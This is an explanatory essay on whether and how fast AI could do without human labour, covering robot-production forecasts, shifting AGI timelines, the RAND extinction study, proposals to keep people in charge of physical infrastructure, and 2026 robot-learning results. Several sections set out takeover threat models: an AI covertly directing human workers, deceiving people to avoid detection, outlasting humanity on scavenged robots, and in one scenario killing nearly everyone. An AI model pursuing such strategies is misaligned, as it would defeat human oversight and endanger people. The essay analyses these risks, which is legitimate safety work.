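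From then on, the scenario's AI designs robots far faster than people could, and the delay comes from buying, assembling and moving equipment. The United States and China set up special economic zones, where the usual rules do not hold up construction. OpenBrain buys car factories and converts them to make robots. American factories make about a million cars a month, so Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that a tenth of those factories might make 100,000 robots a month instead. In the scenario, output is on course for a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, counting driverless vehicles and factory machines as well as humanoids. They cite American carmakers' switch to aircraft and tanks in the Second World War as a precedent, and assume that superintelligent managers would be faster.

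In the AI 2027 scenario, as Scott Alexander summarizes it in *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten), most of the economy is automated by about 2029. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, robot industry has filled the special economic zones by early 2030, and the AI, which no longer depends on human workers, then kills nearly everyone.

Making a million robots a month would make Lee's build-out much shorter. At that rate, factories would make 100 million in a little over eight years, or in just over three if output also doubled every year. Reaching that rate by the end of June 2028 would be difficult. Even if converted plants were making 100,000 robots a month on 1 January, output would have to double about every eight weeks. Waymo, which buys finished vehicles, plans to double its fleet only about every six months. The estimate also treats a robot as roughly as hard to make as a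 car, although carmakers have long-established parts suppliers.

The scenario addresses the objection about permits and regulators with special economic zones, where governments waive the rules because they fear that a rival will do so first. Kokotajlo expects such zones even if people keep AI under control. In April 2025 he told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that he could imagine most people's lives staying much the same while robot factories filled zones nearby. This part of the forecast depends more on politics than on technology, and the scenario has been less accurate about politics. It had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project counted that section as more of a miss because there was no sign of a merger.

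### How the authors changed their dates

The authors considered 2027, the year in the title, the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. In April 2025, the medians for a superhuman coder for Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, were 2027 and 2028 in the two models in AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). A month later, they were 2029 and 2030 in revised versions. In December, the group's new model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), moved the estimates later again. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the result as autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

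Forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to faster progress in programming. Its milestone is an automated coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write software.

| When the authors gave the date | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the scenario | Early 2028 |
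| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 (all the authors of the update) |

In August the AI Futures Project described a simple calculation behind such dates. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain over unaided speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain, which is the speed-up minus one, has to grow from 1 to 19:

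months to automated coder = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21

That gives May 2028. However, the date depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's employees estimated a fourfold speed-up in an internal survey. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04-fold and 1.2-fold, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. If the true figure were 1.1, the same calculation would give 38 months, ending in October 2029.

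Three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic that AI was speeding up research five months earlier than in the scenario. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. This is roughly an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them now think it will likely arrive in 2027, and Patel reports that by late November Kokotajlo also expected superintelligence in 2027.

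These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's own recommendation, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with that delay, the scenario has the economy roughly doubling every year and only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

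Over 20 months, the forecast dates moved later by years and then earlier by years. Almost all the evidence for both changes came from software, and none of it concerned how fast a car factory can switch to making robots. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, that conversion could begin sooner than in the scenario, but it would not necessarily go faster.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Nearly all the driverless-car predictions that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected were too optimistic, but recent forecasts about AI software have mostly been too pessimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. What they predicted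 for the next six months usually happened within 6 to 18 months.

Cotra also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 her median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. The record then was just under five hours. By 5 March she already considered her software forecasts much too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Others changed their minds even faster after using the tools. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said AI agents would take another decade to work properly. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

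Some of the most optimistic forecasts still overestimated the speed of progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. But at that higher rate, three years of forecast progress would take four, a much smaller error than in most of the driverless-car predictions.

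The two records differ largely because they cover different kinds of technology. Todd's comparison covers a year and a half of AI progress, most of it in software, whereas the driverless-car predictions were about machines that had to work safely on public roads. Todd's comparison is good evidence for taking Cotra's dates for AI research seriously, and against putting those milestones decades away. It gives much less reason to trust her dates for mines and power stations, where robots would have to work as reliably as Waymo's cars.

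### How AI could speed up its own adoption

Alexander is a co-author of *AI 2027*, but his own dates are later. In Astral Codex Ten he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He calls the time from AGI's arrival until AI does at least half of those jobs the "diffusion gap", and gives a 25 per cent chance that it will be under three years and 50 per cent that it will be under ten.

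He starts with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has spread faster than the computer did at a similar stage, so he halves that to about ten years. He thinks regulation is the strongest reason to expect a longer gap, but he notes that rules delayed Waymo by only about five years, and he expects AI to prove itself first in jobs that need no government approval.

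Alexander's main reason to expect a shorter gap is that AI can organise its own adoption. A company that bought computers had to hire technicians, security experts and people to write specialist software, then train its staff. An AI able to do those jobs could start connecting itself to the company's systems the day after the company signed the contract, and could also plan the training. He thinks this becomes decisive once AI is superintelligent.

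This argument applies to only part of the work in physical industry. An AI could survey a mine, redesign its processes, write the permit applications and order the equipment, which might save years. It could not by itself make a regulator decide sooner or a factory deliver robots that had not yet been built. Alexander's estimate of ten years is for knowledge work across the whole economy, and Cotra's estimate of a couple of years is for the AI industry alone, so the two do not contradict each other. Still, if offices took ten years to adopt software that needs no new machinery, two years would be very fast for power stations.

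Alexander also expects AI to improve while companies are still adopting it. His median estimate is that AI will take four years to go from AGI to being obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields. That is less than half his median for the diffusion gap, so in most of the futures he considers, superhuman AI exists while people still do much of the office work and probably most of the physical work.

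## The case that a takeover would not wait for robots

If AI became superhuman while people still did most of the physical work, it might take control by using those people instead of replacing them. On this view, a takeover could come years before AI became self-sufficient, meaning able to survive human extinction.

Lee allows 10 to 20 years for the build-out alone, but some recent warnings concern a much shorter period. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. A week later he told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next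 year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

Christiano's forecasts are of a takeover in which AI systems would control Earth as people do now, and a president who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one citizen against the American military. He thinks many people would probably die, but his definition doesn't require any deaths. His forecasts are therefore not evidence that robots will arrive early. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) recounts the scenario Christiano described to Patel, in which AI agents work through computers and institutions, gaining control of the company that made them, then of internet infrastructure, and finally overthrowing the American government.

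Published odds of "doom" often mix takeover with extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use the word for extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control, but Christiano's warning is about systems that don't exist yet.

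### People as the workforce

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In a page of the book's online supplement, *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, they guess that AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had something better. It could take over machines people had already built and use existing robots to build better robot factories. They don't expect a shortage of AI workers to delay this. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025, and a company can copy a trained model in minutes, whereas a person takes decades to raise and train.

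However, making more copies of an AI does not give it more ways to do physical work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a future AI that has no body but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer (Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*). Little of today's industry can be controlled that way. *Contra EY*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, points out that no factory on Earth is automated enough for an AI to seize it and make something else. Even highly automated plants are set up for particular products, and people have to adjust the machines for a new one, load the raw materials, and test or assemble what comes out. A chip line also takes about 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished chips.

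This is a good argument against an AI that steals a factory and runs it alone, but a much weaker one against an AI that places an order, because the factory's own staff would then do the adjusting. The AI would wait months for retooling, as any customer would, rather than the years or decades needed to replace the staff.

People could still refuse to help, or notice what they were helping with. Lee made this objection in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023). He thought an AI would need people who worked on its project for months or years and hid it from their friends and families. He found it hard to imagine how an AI could inspire such loyalty, since it has no friends and can't meet anyone in person.

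His example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a powerful new bomb. Szilard could not build one himself, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The resulting Manhattan Project employed tens of thousands of people, and President Truman, not the physicists, decided how to use the bombs.

The example supports Lee's claim that inventing a weapon doesn't give the inventor control of it. But it counts against his claim about loyalty and secrecy, because most of the project's workers did what their managers asked without knowing they were helping to build a bomb. Similarly, a police officer who sees an arrest warrant on a screen will usually make the arrest without asking how the warrant got there. An AI in Truman's position, or one advising the person in that position, would need few helpers who knew its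 aim.

An AI might not need secrecy either. Companies and governments could openly hand decisions to AI because it made better ones, and later find that they could no longer manage without it. But Lee doubts that people would put up with an AI that told them exactly what to do, and hopes they wouldn't.

Human rulers also depend on people who could refuse to obey them, as Stalin depended on millions. Stalin took several years to gain control, through alliances and appointments inside a party that already held power. Refusal works best when many people refuse together, which is hard when a ruler can watch and replace them. Workers who cut the power to a whole region would also cut off their own families, although they could disconnect a single data centre with little disruption. An AI that copied Stalin's approach would need time, and some people would probably notice. A takeover within three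 years would have to go faster, or begin with AI systems that people had already put in charge.

### How many people AI would need

Cotra's guess of tens of millions of workers applies to today's AI, and she expects the number to shrink. In her debate with Lee, Cotra asked whether an AI civilisation could one day get by with millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee said no, because the scattered jobs that robots couldn't finish would need far more people, though he didn't know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions.

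Lee also argued that if a thousand human bodies were enough, AI could instead use a small fleet of bad robots and repair or replace the ones that broke down each week. So an AI population that needed only a thousand people would already be close to self-sufficient. If he is right, AI would need millions of people for most of the time it depended on them, and the stage at which a few thousand captives or followers could keep it running would be short.

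The two cases call for different kinds of takeover. A few thousand helpers could live in a handful of guarded places, but tens of millions of workers are spread over many companies and countries, and no small group could control them all by force. An AI that needed that many would have to work through the governments, wages and markets that already keep those people working. It would also have a strong reason to keep them alive and reasonably cooperative.

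If AIs still needed even a few thousand human workers, that would be an obstacle to killing everyone. But Cotra's figure covers today's entire AI population and all its supplies. A much smaller AI population could run for years on existing chips.

### Rebuilding from a small stock of robots

Some writers on AI safety argue that AI could survive human extinction with very few robots. They imagine a world where everyone has died and one AI, as able as a brilliant scientist, runs on a single chip powered by a solar panel and controls two crude robots. The robots build more robots from scrap and collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres. Each new chip runs another copy of the AI.

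Solar panels typically last 25 to 30 years, and well-kept chips may last for decades. With nobody left to interfere, the AI would have that long to learn to make replacements. Simpler, far slower machines might be enough, since the AI wouldn't have to recreate today's chip industry, which is designed to make chips cheaply in enormous numbers.

Such a small stock would be fragile. A crude robot would probably build a cruder one, and every repair would use up good parts. The electrical grid would fail within days or weeks, so only equipment with its own power supply would keep running. Even one copy of the AI would have to run on very little hardware, because a few rooftop panels couldn't power thousands of chips.

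The odds depend heavily on how many robots survive. Suppose it takes a million robots to make new panels and chips, and the existing panels have 30 years left. Two robots would have to double in number 19 times, or about once every 19 months. A thousand would have to double only ten times, or once every three years. One fire could also destroy two robots, but not a thousand in different cities. Manufacturers already make humanoids by the thousand, so the argument gets stronger each year, provided that those robots can do useful work without people.

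An AI that valued its survival would compare this gamble with waiting. If it already controlled the people who ran its power stations, it could keep them at work until better robots replaced them. It might gamble anyway if it expected people to shut it down or feared a rival AI. A takeover in which people survive would not require this gamble. The argument matters for extinction because it suggests an AI might not spare people for as long as it needed them.

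### Machines that skip ordinary robotics

Cotra's other route to self-sufficiency, tiny machines that copy themselves, would make the number of humanoid robots a poor guide to the danger. In 2022 Yudkowsky presented a version of this route as the least he would expect from a sufficiently powerful AI. Bacteria already copy themselves from common materials, but that doesn't prove anyone can design a version that does industrial work.

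Lee was sceptical in 2023. In a 1986 book, the engineer Eric Drexler had described microscopic robots that build objects atom by atom. Twenty years later, a major scientific review could not say whether they were feasible, and Lee knew of no meaningful progress since. He added that chip-making, the nanoscale technology that has advanced most, needs factories that cost billions of dollars.

*Contra EY* objects more generally that new technology needs trial and error in the physical world, which an AI can't skip by thinking harder. Until its machines work, the AI also needs people to run the experiments. The essay supports this objection with a list of inventions that had little earlier work to build on.

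| Technology | Interval measured | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Start of the Wright brothers' work to mass production | 27 |
| mRNA vaccine | First synthesis to mass production | 36 |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's theory of relativity to first use | 40 |
| Submarine | First working model to sinking a warship | 63 |

Some projects have gone much faster. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, but it could draw on decades of experience with aircraft. *Contra EY* predicts that AI will need at least 30 years before it can rely on robots instead of people for its supplies.

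The list probably exaggerates the delay. The atomic bomb took six years, counting from Szilard's realisation in 1939. The Wright brothers needed only four of the aeroplane's 27 years to build a successful prototype. Most of the remaining years passed before anyone mass-produced aircraft, a step that would take a self-copying machine much less time. For much of these intervals, few people were working on the problem, whereas a company could set millions of copies of an AI to work on a problem at once.

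Simulation could replace some experiments too. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has already saved a lot of laboratory work. *Contra EY* objected that it couldn't handle groups of several proteins or the small molecules that attach to them, but later versions can. However, predicting a protein's shape is far from enough to build a machine that works reliably outside a laboratory.

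Even a project of four to six years would need laboratories and people to work in them, so this route starts with the same dependence on human labour and the same risk that somebody will notice. The AI would also still need people afterwards if the finished machines could copy themselves but could not maintain power supplies or make something for AI to run on.

### The RAND study of extinction

RAND, an American research organisation, examined the harder goal in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explains the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it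 would try.

Vermeer and his colleagues examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. This is a very high bar, since a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but could not rule out extinction by disease. They judged that heating the climate could be a true extinction threat and could falsify their hypothesis, but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). They concluded that extinction was not plausible unless someone or something intended it, and that even then that actor would have to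 overcome major constraints.

They also found that an AI would need four capabilities for its attempt to succeed. A takeover has different requirements.

| Capability | For extinction, according to RAND | For a takeover in which people survive |
|---|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | Needed | Not needed; seeking control is enough |
| Control of key physical systems | Needed | Needed, but people can operate them for the AI |
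| Ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Needed | Probably needed until people can no longer resist |
| Ability to operate without human maintainers | Needed | Not needed while people do the work |

RAND included the last capability because some isolated communities would survive the first disaster. An AI would have to keep acting against them after the people who maintained its power supply had died or stopped working. This requires somewhat less than self-sufficiency, since the AI would only have to last until it had finished.

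Critics of the RAND study replied that conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of about nine million people, surrendered after German bombing killed roughly a thousand in Rotterdam. If an AI gained control in a similar way, it could cause human extinction later, by any means and at any pace. The critics also saw no reason an advanced AI would use only the three methods the study examined.

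The reply is right that extinction is the wrong test for takeover. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI without robots would need people to serve as its army. On the reply's account, an AI could take control while it still depended on human workers, but it would have to manage without them if humanity later went extinct.

Christiano's concern weakens RAND's claim that extinction would have to be intentional. He worries that many people could die after a takeover because they could no longer keep their environment habitable. An AI that was merely indifferent to people might cause this by expanding its industry.

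Vermeer opposes stopping AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear weapons, restricting chemicals that heat the climate, improving pandemic surveillance, and researching AI safety. Except for the safety research, these measures would do little against a takeover that killed few people.

### Lee's proposal to keep people in control of the physical world

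In his 2023 essay, Lee proposed accepting that some hostile AI systems will exist and limiting what they can do by keeping people in charge of physical assets. He called this approach physicalism. Power plants and pipelines would run on separate networks controlled by workers on site, and human operators would keep control of military drones. Self-driving cars might have a manual override, and governments might limit their number. Lee argued that many of these precautions are worth taking anyway, because terrorists and foreign governments also attack infrastructure.

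To judge the threat, Lee asked the cybersecurity expert Matthew Mittelsteadt for the most important attacks on physical facilities in the previous 15 years. Mittelsteadt named three: a computer worm that slowed Iran's uranium enrichment in 2010, an attack that cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians in 2015, and one that closed an American fuel pipeline for a few days in 2021. Lee concluded that such attacks would remain a nuisance even if AI made them ten times more damaging and 100 times more common, which would mean about 20 a year instead of one every five years.

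In Ukraine, workers restored power within hours by bypassing the computers, which they could do only because they still knew how to run the grid by hand. A company that automated those jobs would lose that defence. The Iranian plant was already cut off from the internet, but the worm still reached it. More recently, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If leading AI companies can't keep such people out, many power companies will probably struggle against a superhuman attacker.

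The proposal is stronger against extinction, because an AI would still depend on human workers. But this protection lasts only while people do the work, and companies have good commercial reasons to automate it. Waymo, for example, is quickly expanding the kind of fleet that Lee suggested limiting.

The proposal offers less protection against a takeover that works through people. A power station could have an isolated network and a full human crew, yet belong to a company whose budgets, hiring and daily orders came from an AI. The crew would then operate the switches as the AI directed. To prevent this, people would also have to keep authority over what the station does, and enough knowledge of how it works to recognise an order they should refuse.

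## Whether robots can do the manual work

Cotra and Lee disagree about arrival time mainly because Cotra thinks humanoid robots probably lack good enough control software, while Lee thinks their bodies fall short too. A company can update the software on every robot it has sold within days of finishing a better version. Better hands and motors take longer because the company has to design them, test them for months or years, and then build new robots.

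### How a robot model works

Ordinary factory robots repeat movements that engineers have programmed. Current AI models for robots instead take in camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel", and output motor commands. *Helix* describes a two-part design for the humanoid robots made by Figure, a Californian company. A slower part interprets the scene and the instruction, and a faster part turns that interpretation into motor commands 200 times a second, so the robot can adjust its grip while the slower part is still processing the next step. A later version adds a third part for balance and smooth movement, which replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

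Training usually starts with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, compares this to puppeteering. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he describes how an operator chooses every movement as the robot repeatedly folds a towel, while computers record the video and the position of each motor. The model learns from these recordings to predict what the operator would do in a given scene.

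Copying people is not enough, because the robot makes small mistakes that the operators didn't make. If the gripper closes slightly too far to the left, the towel ends up in a position that the recordings don't cover, and the next command is more likely to be wrong. Physical Intelligence, a company that makes models for other firms' robots, therefore adds a stage of trial and error. The robot attempts the task many times, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. Its April 2026 model, π0.7, can also learn from failed and slow attempts that engineers have labeled, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM like generalization flaws included*.

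Videos of people doing chores are much easier to collect than teleoperated demonstrations, but they don't contain motor commands. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that training on such videos improved a robot's performance only if its model had already trained on enough varied robot data.

### Measured results in 2026

A company's video of a robot folding a shirt may show the only success in ten attempts, or a robot that a person is controlling remotely. A test that counts every attempt and every human intervention is much more informative.

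Figure published such a test of its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that its robots had never entered, and the robots attempted each of three chores 140 times. An attempt failed if the robot left over a single toy or towel, ran over time, or had to be stopped or helped by a person for safety, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). An AI model and then human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training data for those chores, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026).

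The table compares Figure's results with two other sets. Sunday Robotics, a rival, tested its ACT-2 model on single garments. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes trials in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, controlled a robot arm without robot-specific training.

| Model | Task in each attempt | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5 | Make a bed | 94 of 140 | 67% |
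| Helix 2.5 | Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 87 of 140 | 62% |
| Helix 2.5 | Put away 13 to 15 toys | 56 of 140 | 40% |
| ACT-2 | Fold one garment | 778 of 785 | 99.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Put a block in a bowl | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fit a round puzzle piece into its slot | 2 of 20 | 10% |

Figure's overall success rate was 56 per cent. Sunday's co-founder Tony Zhao replied that useful robots must be reliable as well as able to cope with new places. But the strict rules understate how well Figure's robots handled individual items. If the robot was equally likely to fail on each toy, a 40 per cent success rate with 14 toys means it put each one away correctly about 94 per cent of the time. The same reasoning gives about 89 per cent for each towel. At Sunday's rate, a robot would fold four garments in a row about 96 per cent of the time, though the two companies' tests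 differ too much for a direct comparison.

The robots had already trained on these three chores elsewhere, so the test measured how well they coped with new homes and objects. Figure's previous model needed training data from the place where it would work. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched that model's success rate in homes it had never seen, with half as much data for each chore. A version that hadn't first trained on Figure's recordings of human activity succeeded only about 9 per cent of the time. Neither comparison shows how much better Helix 2.5 would do in a home where it had trained. That difference matters less in a chip factory, which can keep its layout and parts the same, than for repairs to scattered cables and pipes.

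The robots were also slow. Folding four towels took more than five minutes in Figure's demonstration, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). A person would probably need about a minute. Slowness is easier to make up for than unreliability, since a robot working around the clock at a third of human speed does as much in a day as a person does in an eight-hour shift.

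Evidence about new tasks is more limited. A two-armed industrial robot succeeded in folding T-shirts 80 per cent of the time, although Physical Intelligence had no folding data for that robot. In an early experiment with an air fryer, the company's π0.7 model succeeded in only 5 per cent of attempts. After a researcher spent about half an hour improving the instructions, it succeeded in 95 per cent, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*. The model evidently had most of the necessary skill already, but it needed a person to improve its instructions.

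Most of these numbers come from the companies that built the models. Public benchmarks, which let outsiders compare models on the same tasks, can show weaker performance. Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 model, from April 2025, scored 20.5 per cent on one such benchmark, MolmoSpaces, and a smaller model that another company derived from it scored 30.8 per cent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*.

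### Touch and hands

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that robots will not learn human dexterity by watching people. Dexterity is skill at handling objects, including control of force and touch. Video does not record what people feel through the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of each hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, or the force they sense through their muscles and tendons.

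Brooks describes two films from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes four times as long to light one.

The films show how much touch helps, but they also show that a person can do the job without feeling in her fingertips. Half a minute would be fast enough for many industrial jobs. However, the woman had a lifetime of practice with normal fingers, and she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. Some jobs are also impossible by sight alone, such as Brooks's example of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag and picking out the right object.

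Brooks argues that companies are collecting huge amounts of data to train robots but leaving out what matters most, which is touch. Enthusiasts for robot learning point out that AI mastered speech, images and text once it had enough data. Brooks replies that engineers already had good ways to record and encode all three. Telephone companies, for example, had spent decades working out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

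One of Brooks's readers objected that language models learned to write without experiencing the things words refer to, so robots might likewise learn dexterity from vision. Another suggested that other sensors could replace the human sense of touch, and Brooks accepts that they might. He argues against relying on ordinary cameras alone, which he says Figure and Tesla planned to do.

Figure has since added touch sensors to its robots' hands and cameras to their palms. In its demonstrations, a robot picks out single pills and pushes measured amounts from a syringe. Brooks had also cited a list of 15 challenges, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Three months later, Physical Intelligence reported solving several challenges of this kind after further training. These results weaken the claim that robots can't do delicate work at all, but they don't rebut Brooks's complaint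 that robot hands do one task well and then fail at the next.

Brooks also writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, so factories still rely on suction cups and grippers with two parallel fingers. He expects it to take more than ten years for anyone to profit from humanoids with even minimal dexterity. But he also expects that within 15 years there will be plenty of robots that people call humanoids, many with wheels, simple grippers and one to three arms. An AI could run a mine with machines like that, so his forecast is much stronger evidence against artificial humans than against full automation.

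The same is true of Brooks's warning about walking robots. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy to keep its balance, and that energy can injure someone if the robot falls. He advises people to stay three metres away from full-sized walking robots. The danger will delay their use alongside human workers. An AI population that had outlived humanity would not need safety approval, although a falling robot could still wreck expensive machinery.

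### The shortage of training data

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of data he knew of in 2025 from robots operated remotely by people amounted to about one year. If robots needed as much data as these models, and companies kept collecting one year's worth each year, general-purpose robots would be about 100,000 years away.

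He doesn't believe that forecast, and he expects general-purpose robots eventually. But he argues that the obvious shortcuts are unreliable. Simulations work well for walking and flying, but when a robot handles objects, an error of less than a millimetre can make it drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise hand movements from flat images.

Figure is trying to close the gap with video anyway. It pays people to film everyday work, and by August 2026 they were uploading 4.9 years of video each day, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years' worth would take about 56 years. Figure plans to expand collection a hundredfold, which would cut the time to about seven months.

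The videos contain no motor commands, so they are not the data that Goldberg says is missing. But pretraining on them raised Helix 2.5's success rate from 9 to 56 per cent. When Figure doubled the amount of video three times, the model's errors in predicting the robot's next action fell along a smooth curve. 极客公园 notes that the robotics company Generalist had made a similar claim about scale in 2025. However, a smaller prediction error does not guarantee a proportional gain in finished chores, and Figure compared success rates only between full pretraining and none.

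Training robots on video may work for folding towels but fail for fitting a tight electrical connector. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who explains that folding towels doesn't need much force at the wrist, separate control of each finger or a sense of touch, and that an error of one to three centimetres is acceptable.

Goldberg would rather put robots to work on narrow jobs and record what they do. Ambi's parcel sorters collected 22 years' worth of data in four years this way. A fleet of 100,000 robots working around the clock would record 100,000 years' worth in one year, though much of it would be little use if they all did the same job. The data gap is therefore partly a problem of getting started, because companies need robots that are good enough to put to work before they can collect the data to improve them.

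### The argument that brains are the bottleneck

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) concludes that a machine with simple hands can do skilled work if a competent mind controls it. Binder cites the remote manipulators that operators have used to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Operators have also built underwater structures with remotely controlled submersibles and performed surgery through robots. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

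Remote manipulators and prosthetic hooks are good evidence that robots don't need perfect human hands, but weaker evidence that simple hands would be enough for everything. Companies used remote manipulators only where people couldn't go, so slow work was acceptable. A person with a hook can still feel forces through the arm, and often has a normal hand on the other side. These examples also don't show that the machines could work for years without human mechanics.

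Binder and Lee both see changing the work as a way around robots' poor hands. Binder suggests attaching tools directly to robot arms instead of having robots grip them. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, for example with bigger knobs. This would bring the arrival time forward but lengthen the build-out, because someone would have to convert or replace the equipment in existing mines and factories.

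Cotra's side of the argument became stronger in September 2026, when people connected GPT-6 Astra to robots. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that it used a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture, improving over five iterations. Researchers at Caltech and Stanford used it to direct a small Unitree humanoid in a kitchen. It found medicine in a drawer it had seen earlier and threw away a drink carton, with no training for that kitchen. *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (智东西, 2026) notes that the work was slow and that the researchers sped up the video considerably.

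*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared Astra with a conventional control system on a two-armed robot. Astra picked the right object in 90 per cent of attempts and the conventional system in 30 per cent. Each attempt with Astra cost about $5, and the test needed adjustments because the model responded slowly. That delay matters more when a robot has to keep its balance. When Astra tried to control a four-legged robot's walking directly, the robot ran for only five seconds.

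Astra also struggles when contact and force matter, as its 2 successes in 20 attempts with the puzzle piece suggest. According to *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (母, 2026), the robotics founder Xu Huazhe found that Astra could make a robot pick up a chopstick, turn it and hand it over, but not push things with chopsticks, stack boxes or fold clothes. Other founders expect robots to combine a general model that plans the job with a smaller, faster one that controls the movements.

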